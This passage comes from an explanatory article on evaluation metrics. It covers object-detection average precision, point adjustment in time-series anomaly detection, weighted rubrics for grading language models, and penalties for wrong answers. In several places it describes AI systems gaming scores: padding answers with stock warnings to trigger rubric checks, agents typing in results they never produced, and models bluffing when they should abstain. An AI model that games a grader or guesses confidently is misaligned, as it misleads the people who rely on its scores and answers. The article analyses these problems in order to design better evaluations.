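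On LVIS itself, the researchers kept only the 10,000 most confident boxes in each category across the whole data set, which freed space for rarer categories. With the same detector, AP rose by 1.2 points, and by 2.9 points for rare objects, about as much as a typical new method achieves. The limit on boxes per image existed for convenience, but it had begun to determine which detectors looked better. One could defend trading boxes from common categories for boxes from rare ones, since an average over categories gives more weight to the only bicycle than to the second person. The limit matters little on COCO, which has only 80 categories. Raising it there from 100 boxes per image to 10,000 changed AP by 0.1 points.

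### Repairs to average precision

Dave and colleagues recommend dropping the limit on boxes per image and instead counting the 10,000 most confident boxes in each category. Under that rule, many reported improvements on LVIS disappeared. They also propose a second score that puts the boxes of all categories into one list, so a detector does well only if its confidence scores are comparable across categories.

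The other repairs make false positives count wherever they appear in the list. Oksuz and colleagues add up the errors and divide by the number of cases:

LRP error = (sum of the location errors of matched boxes + false positives + missed objects) ÷ (matched boxes + false positives + missed objects)

The location error lies between 0 and 1 and grows as a matched box gets less accurate, so a box that barely passes the overlap threshold no longer counts as perfect. In the example with ten objects, suppose the nine correct boxes are perfect. The wrong box and the missed object then give an error of 2/11, or 0.18. Leaving out the wrong box lowers the error to 0.10, and adding a thousand wrong ones raises it to 0.99. For detectors that report confidence, however, Oksuz and colleagues take the lowest error over all confidence cut-offs, so lower-confidence mistakes can again go unpenalized. Hall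 and colleagues showed this by giving the correct box 100% confidence and the false ones 90%. The output got a perfect score on both mAP and optimized LRP.

Their own measure, PDQ, has no overlap threshold. It gives every pair of box and object a quality between 0 and 1, based on the probability the detector assigned to the right label and to the right pixels. It then finds the best overall pairing, adds up the qualities, and divides by the total number of matched boxes, false positives and missed objects. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 raised mAP but reduced PDQ from 11.9% to 4.4%. PDQ is designed for detectors that estimate the uncertainty in the edges of a box. Ordinary detectors don't, so they score badly even when their boxes look good. Hall and colleagues present PDQ as an addition to mAP for a different task.

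Jena and colleagues propose measuring hedging separately, with two scores. The first rises with the overlap among a detector's own predictions, and the second counts wrongly labelled boxes per object. The first is useless alone because a detector that outputs nothing gets a perfect score.

### One hit for a whole segment

The clearest example of a threshold set too low comes from time-series anomaly detection, which looks for unusual stretches in data such as server traffic or spacecraft telemetry. A detector gives each moment an anomaly score and flags the moment if the score exceeds a cut-off. Evaluators can calculate F1 over individual moments. In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced a more generous rule called point adjustment, which counts every moment in an anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags any one of them.

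The rule was based on the idea that one alarm may be enough for an engineer to react in time. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example of a detector with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.2. Its F1 is 0.32 before adjustment and 0.85 after, with the same alarms.

The rule requires almost no overlap but gives credit for the full length of the segment. Gim and Min (2023), in *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function*, calculate how much a random detector gains from this. If the detector leaves each moment unflagged with probability θ, it misses a segment of N moments entirely with probability θᴺ, so its adjusted recall is 1 − θᴺ. Suppose anomalies make up 5% of the data, each lasts 500 moments, and the detector flags 1% of all moments at random. Its adjusted recall is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.993. False alarms cover about 1% of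 the data and adjusted hits cover nearly 5%, so precision is 0.84 and F1 is 0.91. Without adjustment, the same random alarms would have an F1 of 0.017.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that this happens on real benchmarks. With point adjustment, random scores matched the best published methods. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) summarizes the result by saying that, on most data sets, random scores had the highest F1 of all the methods compared with adjustment and the lowest without it. Kim and colleagues also found that an untrained model did about as well as existing methods even without point adjustment, and proposed it as a new baseline. Some of the published methods may therefore have had little skill, which point adjustment had hidden.

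### Raising the threshold

Kim and colleagues' fix, PA%K, adjusts a segment only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it. With K = 0 it is the same as point adjustment, and with K = 100 it gives no credit for points the detector missed.

The choice of K determines how high a random detector can score. Such a detector flags about the same share of a long segment as of the whole dataset, so it has to flag slightly more than K% of all the data to pass. If 10% of the data is anomalous and K is 20, a random detector that flags just over 20% of the moments gets nearly full recall and a precision of 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.36, for an F1 of about 0.53. With K = 50, flagging just over 50% gives an F1 of about 0.31. To avoid picking one value, some researchers calculate F1 for every K from 0 to 100 and report the area under the curve, as in *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based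 Models* (2023).

A higher threshold also rejects some useful alarms. Gim and Min describe a detector that raises a single alarm at the start of an anomaly, which is what an operator wants. Point adjustment gives it an F1 of 0.933, but PA%K with K = 20 gives it 0.222. A detector that starts late but then flags many moments gets 0.933 under both rules. Gim and Min therefore propose multiplying the credit for a segment by a factor below 1 for each moment of delay. With a factor of 0.7, an alarm two moments late gets 0.49 of the credit.

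They tested the three rules on two sets of spacecraft data (MSL and SMAP) and one from a water treatment plant (SWaT), using random scores and three trained models:

| Data and rule | Random | USAD | GDN | Anomaly Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL, point adjustment | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.829 | 0.943 |
| MSL, PA%K (K = 20) | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.190 |
| MSL, delay factor 0.7 | 0.306 | 0.442 | 0.353 | 0.173 |
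| SMAP, point adjustment | 0.618 | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.882 |
| SMAP, PA%K (K = 20) | 0.496 | 0.298 | 0.318 | 0.410 |
| SMAP, delay factor 0.7 | 0.312 | 0.243 | 0.180 | 0.261 |
| SWaT, point adjustment | 0.453 | 0.548 | 0.552 | 0.917 |
| SWaT, PA%K (K = 20) | 0.453 | 0.548 | 0.520 | 0.217 |
| SWaT, delay factor 0.7 | 0.371 | 0.287 | 0.217 | 0.097 |

Gim and Min conclude that their rule solves the overestimation, but random guessing still beats all three trained models on SMAP and SWaT. The rule does lower the random scores, but it lowers the others too, so a random detector's rank doesn't necessarily fall with its score. Under PA%K, random guessing comes first on SMAP and, narrowly, on MSL.

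Anomaly Transformer has the highest score on all three data sets under point adjustment. Without adjustment, its F1 on each equals the random detector's. On MSL both get 0.191, about what a system would get by flagging every moment, since 10.5% of the data is anomalous. The SWaT figures need some caution because USAD's F1 there is 0.739 without adjustment and 0.548 with it. Adjusting a fixed set of alarms can't lower F1, so the two figures probably come from different cut-offs.

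*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of these metrics, discusses a variant that adjusts a segment only if the first alarm comes within a set number of moments of its start, which makes random guessing much less effective. Where one warning during an anomaly is enough, the survey instead recommends composite F1, which combines the share of segments found with ordinary precision over single moments. The random detector in the 5% example would find 99% of the segments, but its precision would stay at 0.05, so its composite F1 would be under 0.1. Composite F1 keeps the sensible part of point adjustment, that one alarm can be enough, without crediting the detector for hundreds of moments it never flagged.

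Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (July 2026) reports it alongside ordinary F1 and the area under the PA%K curve.

### The best of many random runs

Most of the evidence that the newer metrics resist random guessing came from the people who proposed them. Lyu's July 2026 preprint, *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested 12 metrics with no-skill detectors, which have no information about where the anomalies are. These detectors produced noise, a random walk, a single randomly placed spike, regularly spaced spikes, or a constant score. The main test used 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly. For each series, Lyu took the best score among six real detectors as the reference and counted a metric as inflated if a no-skill detector reached 90% of it. Lyu called a metric "gameable" if it was inflated on at least a quarter of the series.

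Before the main test, Lyu checked the software on synthetic data. Random scores had an F1 of about 0.90 under point adjustment, and PA%K reduced this to 0.28 with K at 20 and 0.18 with K at 50. These results show that the code reproduces the known fault and its repair, but they provide little evidence about real benchmarks.

The results on real data depended mostly on N, the number of random attempts from which one reports the best. With a single attempt, none of the replacement metrics was gameable. With more attempts, they separated:

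| Metric | Inflated series, 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K (K = 50) | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| PA%K (K = 20) | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Affiliation F1 gives credit for alarms that are close to an anomaly in time, even if they miss it. A detector could be off by four times the typical length of an anomaly and still reach 90% of the reference score. A single random attempt scores 0.68 on a typical series, and taking the best of three such attempts was enough to game the metric.

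VUS-ROC and VUS-PR come from the same software package, but VUS-ROC is easier to inflate by taking the best of many attempts. It builds on the ROC area, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A random detector averages 0.5, but when a series has one short anomaly, its score varies widely between attempts, and the best of many can reach 0.9. VUS-PR builds on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision. The typical series is 0.34% anomalous, so a random detector has a precision near 0.0034 and its score hardly varies. With 41 attempts, VUS-ROC was inflated on 131 series where VUS-PR was not, and the reverse never happened.

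If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the best of N would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For affiliation F1, with p = 0.11 and N = 41, this gives 99%, close to the 98% that Lyu found. For VUS-PR, with p = 0.02, it gives 56%, far above the actual 8%. The successes under VUS-PR must come mostly from the same few series. Lyu found that the real detectors do very badly on those series, so even a very low score can reach 90% of theirs.

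The split between the two families held on most, but not all, of the other benchmarks. On SMD, a set of server data, the real detectors were strong enough that even the best of 41 random attempts rarely came close under any of the metrics in the table. On NAB, another collection of series, VUS-PR and PA%K could also be gamed with 41 attempts, on 25% to 29% of series. Lyu recommends that researchers state how many runs they made to get a reported score and prefer metrics based on precision and recall.

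The preprint has a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to help with the code and the writing, and others need to confirm its results. Its design also overstates the danger in many cases. Lyu picks the best attempt separately for each series, while a researcher who reports the luckiest run usually picks one run for an entire benchmark, where good and bad luck on 250 series largely cancel out. The 90% criterion also favours metrics that start near zero. A random detector has to rise from 0.5 to about 0.9 under the ROC area, but from about 0.01 to over 0.4 under VUS-PR. These objections weaken the preprint's estimate of the inflation more than its advice to disclose the number of runs.

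### What each metric can tell apart

*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) examines which pairs of outputs a metric ranks correctly, instead of running random detectors. It defines nine properties a metric should have. For example, a metric should score a detector that catches an anomaly higher than an otherwise identical one that misses it, and should lower the score for redundant alarms, false alarms and delay. None of the 37 metrics the paper analyses has all nine.

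F1 with point adjustment has three of these properties. It rises when the detector catches another anomaly, doesn't depend on when false alarms occur, and falls when a detector with no false alarms raises its first. Delay and repeated alarms within a segment don't affect it. The area under the PA%K curve also has three, including a higher score when the detector flags more of an anomaly, but delay doesn't affect it either. Wagner and colleagues left out metrics calculated directly from anomaly scores, such as VUS-PR, so their analysis can't confirm or refute Lyu's preference for VUS-PR.

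A missing property can be a serious fault or a technicality, because each property has to hold in every possible case. Ordinary F1 fails the requirement that more false positives must lower the score, but only because a detector with no correct alarms already scores zero. The proofs don't show how often a failure would change a ranking on real data.

Wagner and colleagues also constructed a metric, LARM, that has all nine properties. It gives at most one point in total for detections, averaged over all anomalies, and subtracts at least two points for each false alarm. A detector that finds every anomaly but raises one false alarm therefore scores below zero, which is worse than a detector that never raises an alarm and scores zero. Their second metric, ALARM, lets the user decide how many false alarms one detected anomaly is worth, with a default of two.

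## The case for rubrics with weighted criteria

Users of ALARM have to decide only how to weigh false alarms against detections. Scoring an answer to a medical question requires more weights, because the answer can be accurate, complete, safe and clear to different degrees, and these qualities don't matter equally. Proponents of rubrics argue that experts can list the qualities in advance and assign each a weight. A grader then judges each one separately, and anyone who doubts the score can inspect those judgments.

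Rubrics with weighted criteria suit tasks where good answers can look very different. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that search the web and write long reports, using 101 questions and 2,593 criteria. The criteria covered both explicit requests and what a well-informed reader would expect anyway, such as the side effects in an explanation of a treatment. The best agent scored 67.7%. Because each criterion was judged separately, the results showed that unstated requirements and the synthesis of sources accounted for 45% to 50% of the failures, which a single overall mark would have hidden.

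### From criteria to a score

A good criterion tests one thing and contains the answer. For the GIM benchmark, experts wrote "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" instead of "Calculates the length of side AB", so a judge didn't have to work out the length. Patel and colleagues also required the criteria to cover the whole ideal answer without overlapping, since an overlap counts the same merit twice. They rewrote any criterion on which model judges repeatedly reported low confidence.

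The experts then give each criterion a weight. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to 5. Positive weights reward something the answer should contain, and negative weights penalize faults such as factual errors and digressions. The grader's verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and some rubrics allow 0.5 in between. The score is a normalized weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

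Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks about taking ibuprofen for a headache. The rubric gives 5 points for warning of bleeding, 3 for suggesting paracetamol, 2 for advising a call to a doctor or pharmacist, and −4 for recommending a dose of ibuprofen. An answer that gives the warning and the advice but also recommends a dose scores (5 + 2 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.3.

An answer that only recommends a dose scores −0.4. Many evaluators clip scores to the range from 0 to 1, which would raise this one to 0. A dangerous answer then gets the same score as a blank one, and once an answer has reached zero, further mistakes don't lower its score. The upper limit has no effect under this formula, because an answer with every merit and no fault scores exactly 1.

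Adding up points also lets an answer make up for a serious gap with small merits. Sharma and colleagues reserve a weight of 4 or 5 for mandatory criteria, and they consider an answer that misses one fundamentally flawed. Yet in a rubric with 60 positive points, an answer could miss a 5-point mandatory criterion, meet all the others and score 92%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a total of 60% may indicate either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish, and they report failures on mandatory and optional criteria separately. Other evaluators combine the points differently, for example by giving no credit unless an answer meets certain criteria.

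### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics to grade answers in thousands of medical conversations. Physicians wrote its 48,562 yes-or-no criteria, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and covers a specific expectation, such as a correct fact or a timely referral to emergency care.

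Most of the criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI-written summaries of medical searches. The typical summary had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid. GPT-4.1 graded each criterion in a separate request, so its grade on one couldn't directly influence its grade on another.

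### PaperBench's tree of outcomes

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The researchers worked with one of each paper's original authors to break its results down into a tree of ever smaller requirements, stopping when an expert could check a requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves, and each leaf gets a pass or a fail.

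Each weight is relative only to those of its siblings, the requirements that share a parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and this repeats up to the top of the tree. Suppose a paper has a main result with a weight of 3 and a minor one with a weight of 1. The main result has 10 equally weighted leaves and the minor one has 30. Each leaf of the main result is then worth 0.75 ÷ 10, or 7.5% of the total, and each leaf of the minor one about 0.8%. In a flat list of 40 equal criteria, the minor result would make up three quarters of the score just because it has more details to check.

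Besides grading whether the agent's results matched the paper's, Starace and colleagues added leaves for writing the right code and for running it, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. To check the results, they ran each submission on a fresh machine, which exposes numbers that an agent has simply typed into its output. The code leaves are easier to satisfy because the judge decides only whether the code appears correct. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version that grades only those leaves, compared with 24.4% on the full test.

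### Errors and omissions in cancer care

A missing fact and a false one can both fail the same criterion, although a false one is often worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) score the two differently in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. They tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat, using 17,688 criteria. For criteria about clinical decisions, use of evidence and the patient's current state, the grader gives 1 if the criterion is met, 0.5 if it is partly met (where the criterion allows it), 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. All criteria in a category have equal weight, and each category gets its own score, clipped to the range from 0 to 100.

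In their worked example, seven criteria applied to a model's decisions about one patient's follow-up care. The answer met one, partly met three and omitted three. Each criterion was worth 100 ÷ 7 points, so the score was (1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) × 100 ÷ 7 = 35.71. Other sets of verdicts on the same seven criteria would give:

| Verdicts | Sum of factors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 met, 3 partial, 3 omitted | 2.5 | 35.71 |
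| 1 met, 3 partial, 3 errors | 1.0 | 14.29 |
| 2 met, 1 omitted, 4 errors | 0 | 0 |
| 7 omitted | 0 | 0 |
| 7 errors | −3.5 | 0 |

The penalty discourages only wild guesses. If a model is right with probability p, an attempt scores p − 0.5 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than an omission scores when p is above one third. When two tumour stages are equally likely, a model therefore scores higher on average by naming one than by leaving the stage out, even though a wrong stage can lead to the wrong treatment.

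The four outcomes also indicate how to improve a model. When determining how far a tumour had spread, the models got 48.2% of the decision criteria wrong and omitted 3.1%. In follow-up care, they got 1.0% wrong and omitted 30.4%. More detailed instructions may help a model that omits examinations but are less likely to help one that misapplies the staging rules.

Zhang and colleagues score faithfulness to the patient's records and safety separately, with yes-or-no verdicts. This exposed a trade-off that a single total could have hidden. When the request listed everything the answer should cover, decision quality rose in 28 of the 30 models, but faithfulness also fell in 28. The longer requests probably led the models to make more statements, including some that the records didn't support. A blank answer would probably score well on faithfulness because it invents nothing, so the faithfulness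 score is informative only alongside the others.

### How far graders agree

A weighted sum is only as reliable as the verdicts in it. HealthBench's developers compared GPT-4.1 with physicians who had given 60,896 verdicts on the consensus criteria, about two for each response. They used macro F1, here the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 responses and got 0.707. A grader that marked every criterion "met" would score at most 0.5, because its F1 for "not met" would be zero. No grader can score a perfect 1, because it can't match both physicians when they disagree about the same response.

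Other medical benchmarks put that figure in context. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a model judge reached a macro F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another, on 82,500 verdicts each. *MedRealMM* (2026) found that three model judges agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, though the physicians awarded positive criteria more readily.

Starace and colleagues, who developed PaperBench, graded partial replications of five papers by hand and used their grades as the standard for testing AI judges. A judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 at $66 per paper, while random verdicts scored 0.49. The larger o1 scored 0.84 and cost $830. Hand grading takes an expert tens of hours per paper, which is a strong reason to use the o3-mini judge. The developers still consider it less accurate than an expert, and they left tests with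 deliberately misleading submissions to future work.

Three physicians also checked the judge in the cancer-care study, on 108 answers. The judge agreed with a physician 80.1% of the time, while two physicians agreed with each other 84.0% of the time. On the three categories with four outcomes, these two rates were within about a percentage point of each other, so most of the gap must come from faithfulness and safety. The judge agreed with physicians more often on those two categories (84.8% and 91.2%) than on the others, but the physicians must have agreed with one another even more often.

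*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), a single-author study from August, makes the strongest claim for model judges. Six model configurations answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and the same six graded all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores and differences between judges only 0.2%. The rest came from particular judges grading particular answers more leniently or harshly. Six stronger judges gave nearly the same scores, and making a judge reason for longer changed its average score by at most 0.006 of full marks.

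Lin points out that those percentages depend on how much the answers differ. On the six questions without a published rubric, the judges disagreed by 0.080 on a typical answer, slightly less than on most of the other questions. But the answers' average scores were so close together that the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that reflects real differences between answers, was only 0.466. On the questions with rubrics, it was above 0.94. An evaluator comparing several good systems, whose answers also score close together, should expect the choice of judge to matter more than 0.2% suggests.

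Judges can also differ in strictness without changing the ranking. The five judges in GIM produced almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.996, even though some were clearly more lenient than others. Comparing two systems' scores is therefore riskier when different judges graded them.

### Consistent grading is not yet valid grading

Agreement among five judges doesn't show that a criterion is good, because they will also agree on a poor one if they all apply it the same way. No person marked the answers in Lin's study, but Lin included a blank answer sheet, which scored zero every time, and the official answers, which averaged 0.990. So the judges could recognize the two extremes, but most real answers lie between them. The six models' essay scores were within 0.04 of one another, and without human markers Lin couldn't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't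 distinguish them.

Lin's study also raises doubts about how much the criteria contribute. Lin defines a rubric as the official answer plus any criteria, and on 12 of the questions removed first the criteria and then the answer as well. Removing the criteria hardly changed the intraclass correlation, which went from 0.880 to 0.888. Removing the official answer too lowered it to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074 of full marks. For exam questions with an answer key, the key seems to matter much more than the criteria. We can't infer much from this about HealthBench or PaperBench, where the criteria largely take the place of a key.

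A rubric can also miss faults that its writers didn't foresee. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a model inserted errors into answers to HealthBench questions, and graders scored the original and altered versions against the same criteria. If an error doesn't change the verdict on any criterion, both versions get the same score. A confident false statement about a drug can therefore go unpenalized when no criterion mentions it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini also differed significantly in how often they detected the errors. One remedy is to check every claim in an answer, whether or not a criterion covers it.

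Length creates a similar problem, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. A system could end every medical answer with advice to see a doctor and earn points whenever the rubric rewards that advice. Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of their three agents. They attribute this mostly to longer reports containing more information, but say that only an experiment that varies length while keeping content fixed could settle the question. Lin's results fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, yet their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Neither result shows what would happen if developers trained models against a rubric, because neither involved a deliberate attempt to raise scores.

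Showing that a rubric's scores are valid requires evidence from outside the rubric, and PaperBench provides a little. Starace and colleagues had people with doctoral training in machine learning attempt some of the same papers. After 48 hours, their best attempts at three papers averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after an hour, while the people's scores kept rising. A score that mainly rewarded large amounts of plausible code would probably have favoured o1 throughout.

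### Yes-or-no verdicts or scales

Rubric designers often prefer yes-or-no criteria because two graders can mean different things by a 3 out of 5. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared a tree of yes-or-no criteria for health advice with an overall grading method that companies already use. Agreement with a panel of six experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.431 for the existing method and 0.787 for the tree. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that raters ranked systems fairly consistently when they used rubrics written for each case, but agreed poorly on qualities such as explaining information clearly when they used general scales from 1 to 5. Both comparisons changed the content of the criteria as well as the format, so they don't show that yes-or-no verdicts caused the improvement.

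Sharma and colleagues kept the criteria the same and changed only the number of possible verdicts. Model judges' macro F1 against human graders was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts, and fell to 0.53 to 0.57 with a third verdict for partly satisfied criteria. The three agents ranked in the same order either way, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell systems apart. Some of the drop in F1 is expected, because random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the judges average about 0.46 with two verdicts and 0.32 with three, so yes-or-no grading still does better, but by a smaller margin.

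Other studies favour scales or leave the question open. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and models agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5. But panels of models were much less consistent than panels of people on open-ended tasks. For summaries, reliability was 0.573 among models and 0.930 among people. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model judge matched the human grade exactly only 44.4% of the time on graded criteria, but came within one step 87.3% of the time. *Autorubric* concludes that its data don't support yes-or-no criteria as a universal default. A near miss on a five-step scale changes a total score less than a wrong yes or no does, so the rate of exact agreement makes scales look worse than they are.

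The wording of the criteria may matter as much as the format. In Sharma and colleagues' test, adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by about one to four points. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, agreement on yes-or-no verdicts fell by around 20 points, close to chance.

### Who sets the weights

The ibuprofen rubric shows how much weights can affect scores. An answer that only warns of bleeding scores 5 out of 10, and so does one that suggests paracetamol and a call to the pharmacist but leaves out the warning. With equal weights, the first answer would score one third and the second two thirds.

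Benchmarks differ in who writes and weights the criteria. Physicians set the points in HealthBench. PaperBench developed its weights with the original researchers, who know which results matter, and based them on importance rather than difficulty. In ResearchRubrics, one person drafted the criteria, another reviewed them and a third made final adjustments. These "experts" had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose topics they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in the subject of each question.

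Giving every criterion equal weight, as the cancer-care rubric does, partly hides the problem of choosing weights. An author who splits a requirement into three criteria triples its weight. Three specialists in that cancer wrote the templates for the criteria, so how finely they divided each task determined how much its parts counted. Agreement between graders can't show whether these choices are right, because the graders apply the weights without judging them.

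### Rubrics as programs

A plain sum can't make one criterion count only when another holds. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) proposes turning rubrics into Python programs, which can. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can reward alternatives to penicillin and penalize an unqualified recommendation of amoxicillin. A language model writes the program once, and after that no model has to judge the answers. The same answer always gets the same score, and anyone can read the rule that produced it.

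Dhole and colleagues tested nine versions, written by three models with different sets of text-analysis tools, by how often the programs scored the better of two answers higher. The comparison was a small model that judged the same criteria in ordinary language, and GPT-5.5 also chose between the answers without any rubric:

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (general help) |
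|---|---|---|---|
| Best program | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Criteria in ordinary language | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 without a rubric | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The fastest programs took less than a hundredth of a second per answer, about 192 times faster than the small judge. Their accuracy is less certain, because each figure in the top row is the best of nine attempts, and each came from a different version. The version that scored 0.91 on arguments scored 0.42 on HealthBench, where choosing at random would give 0.50. The programs tested on HealthBench also used general criteria instead of the ones physicians had written for each conversation, so the result is only weak evidence about HealthBench's own rubrics.

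A rubric written as code is precise but can still be wrong. One of the generated programs set a maximum of 20 points, but its parts added up to only 19, so no answer could get full marks. Dhole and colleagues also warn that a system could learn to trigger the program's checks without giving a better answer. A program that looks for particular words can't distinguish a warning that fits the patient from the same words pasted into every reply, whereas a model judge might detect the difference.

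## The case for penalizing wrong answers

Pasting the same warning into every reply can raise a system's score, because the warning sometimes earns a point and never loses one. Supporters of penalties want to change that. They argue that a score is harder to game when the honest answer has the highest expected score, because a system then gains nothing by bluffing or exaggerating.

The simplest case is a factual question that a system can decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

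### The incentive to guess

Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A system that answers with a probability p of being right gets p points on average, and a system that abstains gets none, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. A system that made up a date for each of 1,000 unknown birthdays would get about three right. It would outscore a system that said "I don't know" each time, and the score wouldn't show the roughly 997 false statements.

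Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions are unanswerable however large the model is or however well it searches, so better models won't make the problem disappear. The calculation shows what the benchmarks reward, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from them. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the guessing to an earlier stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict text. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after that stage if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once.

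### A penalty tied to confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. A system therefore gains on average by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

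With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives 2 by mistake.) A system that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 60% the expected score is −0.6, so it should abstain. With t = 0 there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

Examiners have long penalized errors in this way. Kalai and colleagues list as examples India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer gives a blind guess an expected score of 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0. That deduction corresponds to t = 0.2, so a student who can rule out at least one option should guess. The half-point deduction in the cancer-care rubric corresponds to t = 1/3.

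Most earlier tests of language models that penalized errors didn't mention the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the confidence threshold for answering in the prompts of mainstream benchmarks, instead of in special tests for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, models that abstain more often have an advantage when it is high and a disadvantage when it is low. If it is stated, a single model can score best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Evaluators can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds, without requiring the model to give its confidence as a number.

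### Rankings with and without a penalty

In a follow-up article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal on four models, using the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They scored the answers first by accuracy and then by a "net score" that subtracts one point for each error, for which they cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. They also repeated the test with the scoring rule in the prompt, in an equivalent form that gives half a point for abstaining and nothing for an error.

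| Model | Accuracy | One point off per error, rule not stated | One point off per error, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 rises from last place to second when wrong answers lose a point. Judging by the first two columns, it left about a third of the questions unanswered, compared with 7% for GPT-5 and 4% for Grok 4. But once the prompt stated the rule, those two gained more and Claude Opus 4.5 was last again. The ranking therefore depends on whether the prompt states the penalty as well as on the penalty itself. Kalai and colleagues caution that they used default settings and didn't equalize costs, so the table isn't a controlled comparison of the four models.

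They found a similar reversal between two smaller OpenAI models. o4-mini answers almost every SimpleQA question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, which abstains often. When the prompt states how errors count, GPT-5-mini does better.

All four models in the table scored below zero when told that the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so a system that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. They were far too confident for those penalties, although newer models have since replaced all four and may do better.

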